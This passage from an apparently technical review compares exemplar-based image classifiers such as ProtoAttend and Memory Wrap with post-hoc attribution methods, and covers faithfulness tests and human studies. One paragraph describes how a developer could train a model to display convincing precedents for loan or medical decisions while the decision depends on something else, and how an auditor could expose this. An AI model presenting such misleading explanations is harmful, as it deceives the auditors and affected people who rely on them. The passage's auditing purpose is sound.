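If deleting exemplars in ranked order changes the prediction after a median of 4 images, and deleting them at random changes it after a median of 9, the ranking identifies images that affect the prediction. If both orders take hundreds of deletions, the individual exemplars are interchangeable, and telling a user that the input resembles many stored frog images would be more accurate than presenting three of them as the reason.

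Swapping tests the exemplars' content separately from the matching. The developer keeps the attention weights fixed but replaces each exemplar's value vector with one from an image of another class. In ProtoAttend, the answer should then change to the new class almost every time, because only the value vectors reach the output layer.

### Finding out whether the input decides alone

In Memory Wrap, the answer could stay the same after every swap. La Rosa acknowledges this possibility most openly for a related system, the Simplified Differentiable Neural Computer (SDNC), which reads text and stores parts of it in a memory. The SDNC's output layer also has a direct connection to the network that processes the input. La Rosa warns that the system may sometimes not use its memory and suggests using gradients to detect such cases. Memory Wrap's training loss does not rule out the same behaviour.

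Memory Wrap's accuracy doesn't show whether the exemplars determine its decisions. La Rosa and colleagues trained the version without an input path separately, so its good results show only that a network can learn to classify from exemplars when it has no other path. The full model also has an input path, and with plenty of data it is no more accurate than a plain network, as one would expect if it didn't use the exemplars.

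To test the full model, a developer could give its output network contradictory evidence. One half of the list would be the embedding of a photographed 5, and the other half would be the mix of exemplars that the model retrieved for a 3. If the model answers "5" for 90% of such pairs, the input image usually determines the answer. As a control, the developer should also combine the embedding of one 5 with the mix retrieved for another 5. If this changes 15% of the answers, the output network is sensitive to any unfamiliar combination, and the developer should interpret the results for contradictory pairs more cautiously.

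In a less artificial version, the developer leaves the network unchanged, removes all the fives from the store, and then classifies photographs of fives. ProtoAttend should get nearly all of them wrong, because its linear output layer can choose "5" only if, for each rival class, at least one exemplar scores higher on "5" than on that class. Any accuracy that Memory Wrap retains must come mainly from the input path. If it still recognises 85% of the fives, showing a user the exemplars explains very little about why it usually gets them right.

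The exemplars may determine the decision only for difficult images, if the input alone is enough for easy ones. It would therefore help to report the results separately for confident and uncertain predictions.

### Randomising the model

An explanation that reflects what a network has learned should differ from the explanation given for a network that hasn't learned the task. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of this in 2018. One replaces the trained parameters with random ones, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels.

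La Rosa ran both on the SDNC, which had to choose the right ending for a four-sentence story from two options. The system ranked the sentences by how often the network had read their words from memory, and La Rosa then gave the network only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked sentence. The table shows how often the network chose the same ending as it had with the whole story.

| Network | Highest-ranked sentence | Lowest-ranked sentence |
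|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 64% | 54% |
| Random parameters | 56% | 55% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 52% | 63% |

In the normally trained network, a random sentence gave the same ending 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking is therefore only modestly informative. With random parameters, the difference between the two sentences almost disappears, so the ranking depends on what the network learned. With shuffled labels, the difference reverses. La Rosa suggests that the network learned to look for the sentence least similar to its input, because many labels now gave the wrong ending.

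These results don't transfer to Memory Wrap, which stores whole images and never writes to its memory while processing an input.

Arık and Pfister unintentionally ran something like the random-parameter test on ProtoAttend when they trained it on L(0) alone, which left its query and key layers at their random initial values. That network had low label agreement, which suggests that the exemplars depend on how training changes these layers, although its encoder also differs from the fully trained network's.

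For images, it would be risky to judge such a test by eye. Even a network with random parameters responds to colours and edges, so a blue picture may retrieve other blue pictures and the display may look reasonable. It is safer to measure how much weight the lists have in common before and after randomisation. For weights p_j and p′_j on stored image j, this is

overlap = Σ_j min(p_j, p′_j),

which is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they share no exemplar.

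The table summarises the tests in Arık and Pfister's 2019 preprint and in La Rosa's thesis.

| Test | ProtoAttend | Memory Wrap |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | No | Yes |
| Removing or swapping exemplars | No | No |
| Deciding without the input path | Yes, by design | Only in a separately trained version |
| Random parameters | In part, through L(0) | Only for the SDNC |
| Shuffled labels | No | Only for the SDNC |

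The claim that ProtoAttend's explanations are faithful thus rests mostly on its design, which supports the claim well. Experimental tests of faithfulness are more important for Memory Wrap, but few have been done.

### Does the debate about attention apply here?

Researchers, mostly in language processing, have argued for years about whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to almost the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that a trained model's attention weights cannot vary independently of its other parameters, and that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?* (Meister et al.,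 2021) found little evidence that sparsity makes attention more interpretable. One reason is that the vector at a word's position may also contain information about many other words.

This last problem largely disappears when the stored items are separate images. A language model encodes each word in context, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the content of the sentence before it. La Rosa saw this in the SDNC, where the highest scores could fall on punctuation at the end of a sentence. Memory Wrap and ProtoAttend encode each stored image separately, so a boot's vector contains no information about the sneaker stored next to it.

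The objection that other weights could give the same decision still applies, and a large store makes it stronger. ProtoAttend's value vectors for Fashion-MNIST have 64 numbers. Any weights that sum to one and give the same weighted average of these vectors lead to exactly the same decision, so the 32,768 unknown weights have to satisfy only 65 equations. If softmax gives every stored image some weight, there are infinitely many solutions. Sparsemax may leave fewer, but similar images will often be interchangeable.

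Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies here. For a given input, a trained ProtoAttend model computes only one set of weights and uses it to produce the answer. The weights correctly describe this calculation, but they do not show that the model needed these particular images to reach that answer.

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies a case closer to an exemplar store, using mosaics of nine CIFAR-10 images. One image showed a car, an aeroplane or a bird, and its class determined the correct answer. The other eight came from the remaining seven classes. One network scored the nine images separately, and another classified their weighted average. Training used only the correct answers, with no labels for which image mattered.

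| What the model averaged | Weights | Accuracy | Relevant image scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Softmax | 95.04% | 79.77% |
| Raw images | Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.76% | 79.97% |
| Raw images | Sparsemax | 95.80% | 91.43% |
| Encoded images | Softmax | 95.12% | 86.21% |
| Encoded images | Softmax with entropy penalty | 95.39% | 83.64% |
| Encoded images | Sparsemax | 94.23% | 85.54% |

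In the first row, the model must have answered correctly for at least 15% of the mosaics while giving the highest score to an irrelevant image. Sparsemax helped a great deal, but only when the model averaged raw images rather than encoded ones. ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap average encoded images, so the lower half of the table is more relevant to them. The entropy penalty shortened the lists without improving the choice of image. With raw images, it reduced the average number of images with more than 1% of the weight from 4.2 to 3.5, but the relevant image scored highest about as often as before.

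Using simple artificial data, Pandey and colleagues identified three ways in which an accurate model can attend to the wrong thing. The scoring network may treat one of the relevant classes as background, and the classifier learns to recognise that class from what is left in the mix. Both networks may be too simple for their tasks but make errors that cancel out. Or the classifier may be powerful enough to find the answer in an almost evenly weighted mix, so the scoring network never has to learn which image matters. In each case the model was 100% accurate but gave the relevant item the highest score only about 70% of the time.

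The last of these is a particular concern for Memory Wrap, whose hidden layer makes the output network more powerful than ProtoAttend's linear one. However, a mosaic has only one relevant image, whereas many stored boots may be equally good evidence for "boot". The weights in these experiments also described the calculation accurately, since the irrelevant images did enter the average, but a person would misunderstand them. The same is true of the ProtoAttend model that recognised trousers by attending to other clothes.

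### When the displayed images guarantee the answer

Under a stricter standard from formal logic, an explanation is *sufficient* if every input that fits it gets the same prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) applies this standard to ProtoPNet's learned prototypes.

The paper's example is a classifier with five prototypes that distinguishes two kinds of penguin. For one photograph, the similarities to the prototypes are (1, 3, 1, 8, 2), and the output layer gives "emperor penguin" 47 points and "royal penguin" 115. An explanation that displays only the best match shows the beak of a royal penguin, with a similarity of 8. A second photograph with similarities (6, 7, 1, 8, 2) would get the same explanation but a different prediction, because "emperor penguin" would score 137 points and "royal penguin" 115.

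Soria and co-workers then counted how many of the best-matching prototypes an explanation must include to rule out any such second photograph. They assumed that each omitted prototype could have any similarity between zero and the lowest one shown. All the models started with ten prototypes per class.

| Data set | Average number needed | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
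| MNIST | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

An explanation must include about two fifths of the prototypes on CIFAR-10, and about nine tenths on CIFAR-100, to guarantee that they determine the label. No one would look through 897 prototypes to understand one label. However, the guarantee must hold even for combinations of similarities that real photographs may never produce, so an explanation can fail this test and still be reliable in practice.

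The number of matches needed for a guarantee also depends strongly on the network's design. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other prototype networks. On the birds, the average number of top matches needed was 314 for ProtoPNet, 95 for a version with Gaussian prototypes, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. Accuracy ranged from 81.4% to 86.8%, and TesNet was the most accurate, so short guarantees did not require low accuracy. The number of matches varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 38 for PIP-Net.

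Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its output layer, which has few connections and no negative ones. On photographs of pets, they needed an average of 30 prototypes to obtain a guarantee when they started with those connected to the predicted class, compared with 131 when they went down the list of best matches. TesNet did better still on the pets, needing 4.4% of its prototypes, or about 16 if it had ten per class.

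Unlike these networks, ProtoAttend attends to whole stored images. At α = 1, its class scores depend only on the exemplars and their weights, so two inputs with the same complete list of exemplars and weights always get the same prediction. With sparsemax, this list may contain only four or five images, so a short explanation can be enough to determine the prediction.

If the display leaves out some exemplars, a guarantee is still possible. Let m_j be the lead of the predicted class over a rival when the output layer receives only exemplar j, let P be the total weight on display, and let m_min be the smallest such lead for any image in the store. The prediction is certain to beat that rival if

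Σ_displayed p_j m_j + (1 − P) · m_min > 0.

Suppose the two heaviest exemplars have weights 0.5 and 0.3 and favor the predicted class over a rival by 4 and 3 points, while the worst image in the store puts it 12 points behind. Displaying only the first exemplar gives 2 − 0.5 × 12 = −4, which does not guarantee that the predicted class stays ahead whatever the hidden exemplars are. Displaying both gives 2.9 − 0.2 × 12 = 0.5, which does. The developer has to repeat the calculation for every rival class, but can compute the leads of all the stored images in advance. An interface could use this rule to decide how many pictures to show.

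This argument fails for Memory Wrap, for much the same reason as in the penguin example. Two photographs can have the same exemplars with the same weights and still get different predictions, because their embeddings differ. Soria and colleagues derive limits on cosine similarity which show that a close match to one exemplar only loosely constrains how similar the input is to other stored images. For example, if an input has a similarity of 0.9 to an exemplar, and the exemplar has a similarity of 0.8 to another stored image, the input's similarity to that image can be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98.

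Even ProtoAttend's guarantee covers only the step after matching. It shows that these exemplars lead to "boot", but not that the encoder selected them for relevant features.

### Small changes and deliberate deception

An explanation is also less useful if an invisible change to the input changes its exemplars. Schlinge and colleagues cite work by Hoffmann and colleagues showing that ProtoPNet has trouble with image compression and with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. Exemplar classifiers may share these weaknesses because they also depend on a neural encoder.

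The distance between two lists of sparsemax weights never exceeds the distance between the lists of scores that produced them. So if a small edit to an image changes the exemplars abruptly, the cause is the encoder or the scaling of the scores. To check for this, a developer could save each test photograph at several compression levels and calculate how much the lists of exemplars overlap. Cases where the overlap falls to 0.1 but the prediction stays the same deserve particular attention, because a user would see a different explanation for the same prediction.

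An input path also makes it easier to deceive people on purpose. A developer could train the output network to rely on the input, and separately train the attention to select stored images that look convincing. For a loan or a medical diagnosis, the model could display respectable precedents while the decision depended on something else. Every displayed image would have a weight above zero, and the model could easily pass the matching test. An auditor would have to remove or swap the exemplars to discover that the decisions did not depend on them.

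## Comparing the exemplars with those that other methods pick

Several post-hoc methods select training images to explain an ordinary network's answer. They often pick different images for the same input because they measure different things.

### Three ways to pick images for a finished network

*Nearest-neighbour lookup* returns the training images whose embeddings are closest to the input's, usually by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Poché and colleagues describe a variant by Kenny and Keane that compares heatmaps instead of embeddings, so two images count as similar if the same features contributed to their predictions. However, researchers have questioned whether heatmaps capture how a network works.

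*Influence functions* estimate how much the loss on an input would change if a particular image had been missing from the training set. Measuring this directly for every CIFAR-10 training image would take 50,000 extra training runs. Koh and Liang popularised a shortcut for neural networks in 2017. Apart from a constant factor, the estimated influence of training image j on input i is

g_i · H⁻¹ g_j,

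where g is the gradient of an image's loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that removing image j would raise the loss on the input, so the image helped. A negative value means that it did harm.

For a ResNet-50 with 23 million parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of a convex loss, which is generally untrue of deep networks. Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates are fragile for this reason. Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates approximate a quantity other than the effect of retraining, and that this quantity is still useful for explanations.

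*Representer points*, proposed by Yeh and colleagues in 2018, split a class score into contributions from the training images. The method requires a penalty λ on the squared weights of the last layer during training. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

score for class c = Σ_j α_jc (f_j · f), with α_jc = ([y_j = c] − π_jc) / (2λn).

Here f is the input's vector in the last hidden layer, f_j is the vector of training image j in the same layer, π_jc is the probability that the network gives class c for image j, and n is the number of training images. A training image of a boot to which the network gives a 60% probability of being a boot has an α for "boot" four times as large as one to which it gives 90%.

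This is an exact sum of contributions, like ProtoAttend's mix, but over the whole training set. The factor α_jc is also the same for every input, so a few difficult boots can rank near the top for many different boots. This may be why Sui and colleagues argue that representer points explain a class more than an individual prediction.

### Does attention measure influence?

Arık and Pfister argue that attention and influence functions are closely related. A matrix such as H⁻¹ can always be factored as ΞΣΨᵀ, and the influence then becomes

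(Ψᵀ g_j) · (ΣΞᵀ g_i).

Both sides apply the same complicated function, the gradient, to an image, and each then applies its own linear map to the result. ProtoAttend likewise passes both images through one encoder, then uses one layer to produce the key and another to produce the query, and takes their dot product. Arık and Pfister note that the gradients depend on the images' labels, whereas the encoder receives only the images.

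The shared form is weak evidence that the two measure the same thing, because any table of scores between inputs and stored images can be written as dot products of two sets of vectors, if the vectors are long enough. Nearest-neighbour lookup by dot product also has this form, but Arık and Pfister cite Koh and Liang's finding that neighbour lookup captures the effect of training far less accurately than influence functions do.

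The missing label can even reverse the answer. Suppose the network gives an input a 90% probability of being a boot and a 10% probability of being a sneaker, and a stored image has the same embedding and the same probabilities. If we consider only the last layer and ignore H, the influence is proportional to

(r_i · r_j)(f_i · f_j),

where r is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, with the predicted class standing in for the input's label. If the stored image's label is "boot", r_i · r_j is 0.02. If its label is "sneaker", the product is −0.18. The wrong label makes the influence nine times as large and turns it from helpful to harmful. With the network held fixed, the attention weight is the same in both cases.

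Influence concerns the effect of removing an image before training, which would alter the encoder and the output layer, whereas an attention weight describes one prediction with all the parameters fixed.

A dot product can approximate influence, but only if the encoder is trained for that purpose. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, an encoder whose dot products serve as influence scores. AirRep is trained on automatically generated data so that its scores reflect how the underlying model's predictions depend on that model's training examples. ProtoAttend's loss has no term that trains its dot products to approximate influence.

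*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a language model that retrieves similar training texts. It presents the retrieved texts as evidence of what the model represents as similar, and states that they are not causes of the output. It considers such retrieval meaningful if it uses the same encoder as the prediction, as both ProtoAttend and Memory Wrap do.

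### Side-by-side displays

Arık and Pfister compared ProtoAttend's exemplars with those picked by representer points and influence functions, using photographs from Animals with Attributes. For a chimpanzee, a zebra, a dalmatian and a tiger, they judged ProtoAttend's exemplars very similar to the input. The exemplars shared the chimpanzee's body shape and background, the dalmatian's spots and grass, and the tiger's stripes and head position. Arık and Pfister thought representer points captured these similarities less well.

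The ProtoAttend paper finds the exemplars for three other animals less satisfactory. Those for a bat had a similar wing, those for an otter showed several otters against a similar background, and those for a wolf had a similar colour and furry head. But the data set seemed to contain better matches for all three. Representer points did no better on these images. The fourth disappointing case was the leopard with a single exemplar. On CIFAR-10, ProtoAttend's exemplars looked like meaningful members of the class, while the other two methods sometimes picked images of a different class.

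Many of the inputs came from Yeh and colleagues' paper, so Arık and Pfister did not simply choose pictures that suited their method. But they judged only a few displays, and did so themselves, and ProtoAttend had classified all the animals in the larger display correctly. They also left out nearest-neighbour lookup, the simplest alternative and probably the strongest for finding similar pictures.

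ProtoAttend's column explains a different classifier from the other two columns, because ProtoAttend had its own trained layers on top of the ResNet-50 features. Also, an influential image need not look like the input or share its class. For example, a sneaker that moved the boundary between boots and sneakers may have affected a boot's classification more than another boot did. The displays suggest that ProtoAttend finds more recognisable matches, but not that the other methods are wrong about influence.

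### Memory Wrap against two lookups

The comparison for Memory Wrap uses numbers. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2022), in *A self-interpretable module for deep image classification on small data*, took the heaviest exemplar that the network assigns to the input's predicted class. They compared it with images that two post-hoc methods selected from the same store: KNN*, based on Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour search, and CHP, a refined version of neighbour search. A fourth option was a random stored image with the same predicted class as the input. They used two scores, and lower is better for both:

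- *Input non-representativeness* is the sum of the absolute differences between the class scores of the input and those of the selected image.
- *Prediction non-representativeness* is the cross-entropy of the selected image's output, with the input's predicted class as the target. It is low if the network confidently assigns the selected image to that class.

The post-hoc methods did best on the first score, which they are designed to minimise. Memory Wrap did worse, but clearly better than random choice. On the second score, Memory Wrap was slightly ahead of all the others, and random choice sometimes beat the post-hoc methods.

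The two scores disagree when the network is unsure. Suppose it gives an input 2.1 points for "boot" and 2.0 for "sneaker", and the store contains an ambiguous shoe and a typical boot:

| Stored image | Boot | Sneaker | Input non-representativeness | Prediction non-representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous shoe | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Typical boot | 6.0 | 0 | 5.9 | 0.002 |

The ambiguous shoe is much better by the first score but much worse by the second. If the input were a clear boot with scores of 6.1 and 0.1, the typical boot would be better by both.

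La Rosa and colleagues explain their results as follows. For an uncertain input, CHP and KNN* select other uncertain images, some of which the network assigns to another class. Memory Wrap uses both same-class exemplars and counterexamples to make its decision, so the same-class exemplar with the largest weight tends to be a clear case, and the counterexamples show the uncertainty. Someone who sees only the typical boot, for example, would not learn that the network nearly chose "sneaker".

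Memory Wrap's advantage on the second score may come largely from how it chose its exemplar. It could pick only images with the input's predicted class, whereas the post-hoc methods could apparently pick images of any class. Random choice had the same restriction, which would explain how it could beat the two post-hoc methods. A fairer test would restrict all four methods. The second score also ignores whether the exemplar resembles the input, so a method could do very well on it by showing the same typical boot for every image of a boot.

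### The same lookup on an ordinary network

La Rosa and colleagues also ran a more direct control, using a plain MobileNet-v2 and 100 random training images. They applied sparsemax to the cosine similarities of the embeddings, as Memory Wrap does. In the matching test, with 5,000 training images, the image with the largest weight got the same prediction as the input in 92.28% of cases on SVHN, against 94.47% for Memory Wrap. The figures were 85.56% against 91.76% on CIFAR-10, and 74.11% against 78.45% on CINIC-10.

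Training with the store therefore raises the matching rate, and the gap widens to between 7 and 10 percentage points with 1,000 training images. But the images picked for the plain network also matched most of the time, even though its predictions never used them, so a high matching rate is not evidence that the images influenced the predictions.

The lookup can also warn that the plain network may be wrong. On SVHN with 5,000 training images, a counterexample ranked first for 7.72% of the test images, and the network classified only 47.81% of those correctly. These images account for about 28% of its errors, compared with about 40% for Memory Wrap at nearly the same rate of warnings. When there was no counterexample, the plain network was right 97.42% of the time, almost the same as Memory Wrap's 97.84%, but fewer images had no counterexample (45.82% against 56.88%).

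### Scores for counterexamples

La Rosa and colleagues compared Memory Wrap's counterexamples with artificial ones from a method that alters the input until the prediction changes. They scored both kinds using autoencoders, which are networks that compress and rebuild images. One score, IM1, measures whether an autoencoder trained on the counterexample's class rebuilds the counterexample better than one trained on the input's class. Both methods scored between 0.98 and 1, where 1 means the two autoencoders did equally well, so IM1 barely distinguishes the two methods.

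A second score, IM2, compares the rebuilt image with one rebuilt by an autoencoder trained on all classes. Lower is better, and Memory Wrap scored about 0.17, compared with about 0.27 for the artificial images. Real photographs have an advantage on this score because they come from the data used to train the autoencoders. For a data set of 2,000 images, Memory Wrap took less than two minutes and the other method took more than 400 minutes. However, an altered input can isolate a small change that would flip the prediction, which a stored photograph rarely can.

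### Class and subclass tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, propose three minimal tests for any method that picks training examples:

1. *Model randomisation*: the ranking of the training examples should change under Adebayo and colleagues' random-parameter test.
2. *Identical class*: the top example should have the class that the network predicts for the input.
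3. *Identical subclass*: the top example should belong to the same finer category as the input, even though the network never learned these categories by name.

For the third test, they randomly divided the existing classes into two groups, A and B, and trained the network to tell only the groups apart. If cats and frogs both belong to A, the top example for a cat should still be a cat. They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets. The table shows average success rates for some of the 14 measures.

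| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between raw inputs | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Dot product in the last hidden layer | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function, normalised | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

All of these passed the randomisation test except the raw inputs, which don't depend on the network, and the dot product. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients. The gradients contain the labels, so its near-perfect result on the class test is less impressive than it looks. But it also did best on the subclass test, where labels help little.

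Dot products and influence functions fail because a few training examples have extremely long vectors. An example of length 20 with a cosine of 0.05 to the input ranks above one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, because 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, the same few images ranked highest for many inputs, whatever their class. Dividing by the lengths removes the problem, which is why the normalised influence function does much better.

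Hanawa and colleagues did not test classifiers with built-in explanations. Memory Wrap uses cosines, so long vectors can't dominate its matching. ProtoAttend uses dot products, but it trains the queries and keys for matching, and its high label agreement suggests it would do well on the class test. A developer can check whether long vectors dominate by counting how often each stored image serves as an exemplar. If one boot appears in the explanations for half the boots in the test set, its key may be too long.

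The subclass test would be more informative for both systems, because they are trained only to predict the right class. The last hidden layer did no better than raw inputs on this test, which suggests that a network can lose distinctions within a class when its task doesn't require them. A ProtoAttend model trained to separate animals from vehicles might pick frog images to explain a cat image and still have a label agreement of 1.

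### Similarity and influence in recent models

Recent comparisons between similarity search and training influence mostly concern models that generate images or text. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tests each method by removing its top-ranked images from the training set, training a new model, and measuring how much the loss on the generated image rises. It warns that removing images that are similar under a standard embedding doesn't necessarily raise the loss much. But embedding search takes tens of milliseconds, while generating an image takes 21.5 seconds and influence methods take even longer.

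*Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) is more favourable to similarity search. Its tests removed large groups of training images, and similarity search with DINOv2 did slightly better than a method based on the generator's own calculations. Removing whole groups may help similarity search, because an image's near-duplicates disappear along with it. The rankings also changed when the models were trained from a different random start, so even an exact measurement of influence would partly reflect the particular training run.

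For language models, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites earlier experiments with BERT in which similarity and gradient methods correlated only modestly. None of these results directly measures attention in an image classifier, but they show that similar examples are a usable substitute for influential ones in some settings and a poor one in others, so a developer has to check any claims about influence by retraining.

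### Choosing between a lookup and built-in attention

A plain nearest-neighbour lookup is enough if people only need to see similar cases. It works with an existing classifier without changing its accuracy, and it can find likely labelling errors or show that an input resembles nothing in the training set. Cosine similarity in the last hidden layer is a sensible default. When a prediction is uncertain, the display should also include the nearest image from the runner-up class.

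If the answer also has to be based on the images the lookup retrieves, the simplest option is a vote among the neighbours, which lowered accuracy only slightly on small subsets of SVHN. ProtoAttend with sparsemax takes longer to train, but is worth using when a vote is not accurate enough and the explanation has to account for the decision. For example, an auditor may want a short but complete list of the stored cases behind a score, with the contribution of each.

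Memory Wrap gives less certainty that the exemplars influenced a prediction, because its classifier also receives the input's encoding directly. With few training images, its gain in accuracy may still justify using it. With plenty of data, a developer should first test whether removing or swapping the exemplars changes the predictions. If they hardly change, using the plain network to look up similar training images provides much the same information with less training.

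Influence functions can suggest which training images caused an unwanted behavior in the classifier, and retraining without those images shows whether the behavior disappears. Neither a lookup nor attention can establish which images were responsible.

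## Testing whether the exemplars help people

An auditor can check a list of exemplars with arithmetic, but most people will look at the pictures and decide whether to believe the label. Testing whether the pictures improve that decision requires experiments with people. Arık and Pfister ran a small one for ProtoAttend.

### What ProtoAttend's raters scored

Arık and Pfister picked test photographs at random from Animals with Attributes. They told seven raters, who knew no details of the test, which animal the network had predicted. The raters then saw one extra image and scored how much it helped explain the prediction. Each rater scored 50 to 80 images.

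| Extra image | Mean score out of 5 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar with the largest weight | 4.33 | 4.24 to 4.42 |
| Random image of the predicted class | 3.97 | 3.85 to 4.09 |
| Random image of any class | 1.33 | 1.24 to 1.42 |

The top exemplar scored 3.00 points higher than a random image from any class. A random image from the predicted class scored 2.64 points higher, which is 88% of that gain, so choosing the image by attention added only 0.36 points. The random image from any class is also a weak baseline, because it usually showed the wrong animal, such as a whale for the label "zebra".

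The intervals for the top two scores don't overlap, so the gap of 0.36 is probably not due to chance. That conclusion is less certain if the intervals treat every rating as independent, because all the ratings came from seven people and one unusual rater could shift an average noticeably.

Arık and Pfister also describe the question put to raters in two ways: in the text, as how much the image helped to explain the predicted class, and above the results table, as how much it helped in guessing the class. Raters would not need help to recognise a zebra, so some may have scored how alike the two pictures looked instead.

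The model's accuracy was above 91%, so nearly all the ratings must concern correct predictions. A rater who scored 50 to 80 images would have seen about four to seven mistakes at most. A high score for one of these mistakes would mean that the exemplar made the wrong label look right. The study did not measure whether the exemplars helped anyone to catch the model's errors or to predict its answer for a new photograph. It also did not compare the exemplars with images from an ordinary nearest-neighbour lookup, which might have scored just as well.

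The Memory Wrap experiments described so far all measure the network's outputs, and none involved human participants. The same is true of the results given above for later classifiers with sparse attention. Evidence on whether exemplars help people therefore has to come from studies of related kinds of explanation.

Some of the newest studies also collect mainly opinions. *XSPLAIN* (Galus, Farganus et al., 2026) explains the classification of three-dimensional objects by showing training examples with similar active regions. The study's 51 participants chose these explanations as the best 48.4% of the time, significantly more often than the alternatives. The method selects examples after the classifier is finished and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, so the examples play no part in the decision.

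*ProDG* (2026) uses generated pictures instead of stored photographs. Participants rated how similar the pictures were to the input, then chose between an explanation built from the classes the model favoured and one built from random classes. On ImageNet, they chose the explanation built from the favoured classes significantly more often than chance. Random classes are again an easy baseline to beat, as ProtoAttend's ratings show.

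### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) measured participants' decisions about whether a network's label was right. Participants saw a photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap of the important pixels, and one group saw the three nearest training images. These images always came from the predicted class and were retrieved post hoc, meaning the network had not used them to choose the label.

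The study had 320 lay participants. About half worked with ImageNet photographs and the rest with images of dog breeds. Each participant answered 30 questions that counted. In each collection, the network had classified a third of the images correctly and misclassified the rest, half of which were adversarial.

| What participants saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
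| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Confidence and three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Nguyen and colleagues report that on ImageNet, people shown the neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM, but not significantly better than people shown only the confidence score. On dogs, people shown the neighbours did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. All the results on dogs are poor, since someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time.

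Before each question, every participant also saw a definition of the predicted class and three training images of it, picked at random from those the network had classified correctly with high confidence. The confidence-only group therefore already knew what the class looked like. If the gain of 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet is real, it comes from showing *similar* images in addition to typical ones. ProtoAttend's 0.36 points came from the same comparison, but this study measured whether people were right.

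In one example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The three lorikeet exemplars shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. Exemplars also helped people accept correct labels when the animal was partly hidden.

With dogs, the neighbours often belonged to a breed that looked almost the same as the true one, and lay people could not tell the two apart. The harm came from the adversarial images. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the collection, people who saw neighbours were right 82.88% of the time. Accepting every label with a confidence of at least 50% gave an accuracy of 81.14%, and people who saw only confidence scores or heatmaps scored lower still.

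Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00%. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the difference is in the same direction as for lay people.

### When the prototypes are part of the decision

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, two classifiers that decide by comparing the input with learned prototypes. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. Participants saw a simplified version of the matches the model used to make its decision. The researchers also tested two kinds of heatmap, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each.

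In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (percentage points) | Right choice among four |
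|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmaps) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

An explanation doesn't help if it makes people believe every prediction, so the difference between how often they believe correct predictions and how often they believe wrong ones matters more than either rate alone. Even ProtoPNet's difference of 19.6 points is small in practice. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 birds. A person who believed its predictions at ProtoPNet's rates would accept about 59 of the 80 correct ones and reject about 9 of the 20 wrong ones, judging about 68 of the 100 correctly. Someone who believed every prediction without looking at the explanations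 would judge 80 correctly.

Participants' similarity ratings also differed from the models' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship either. An exemplar classifier's scores could also fail to match what people see as similar.

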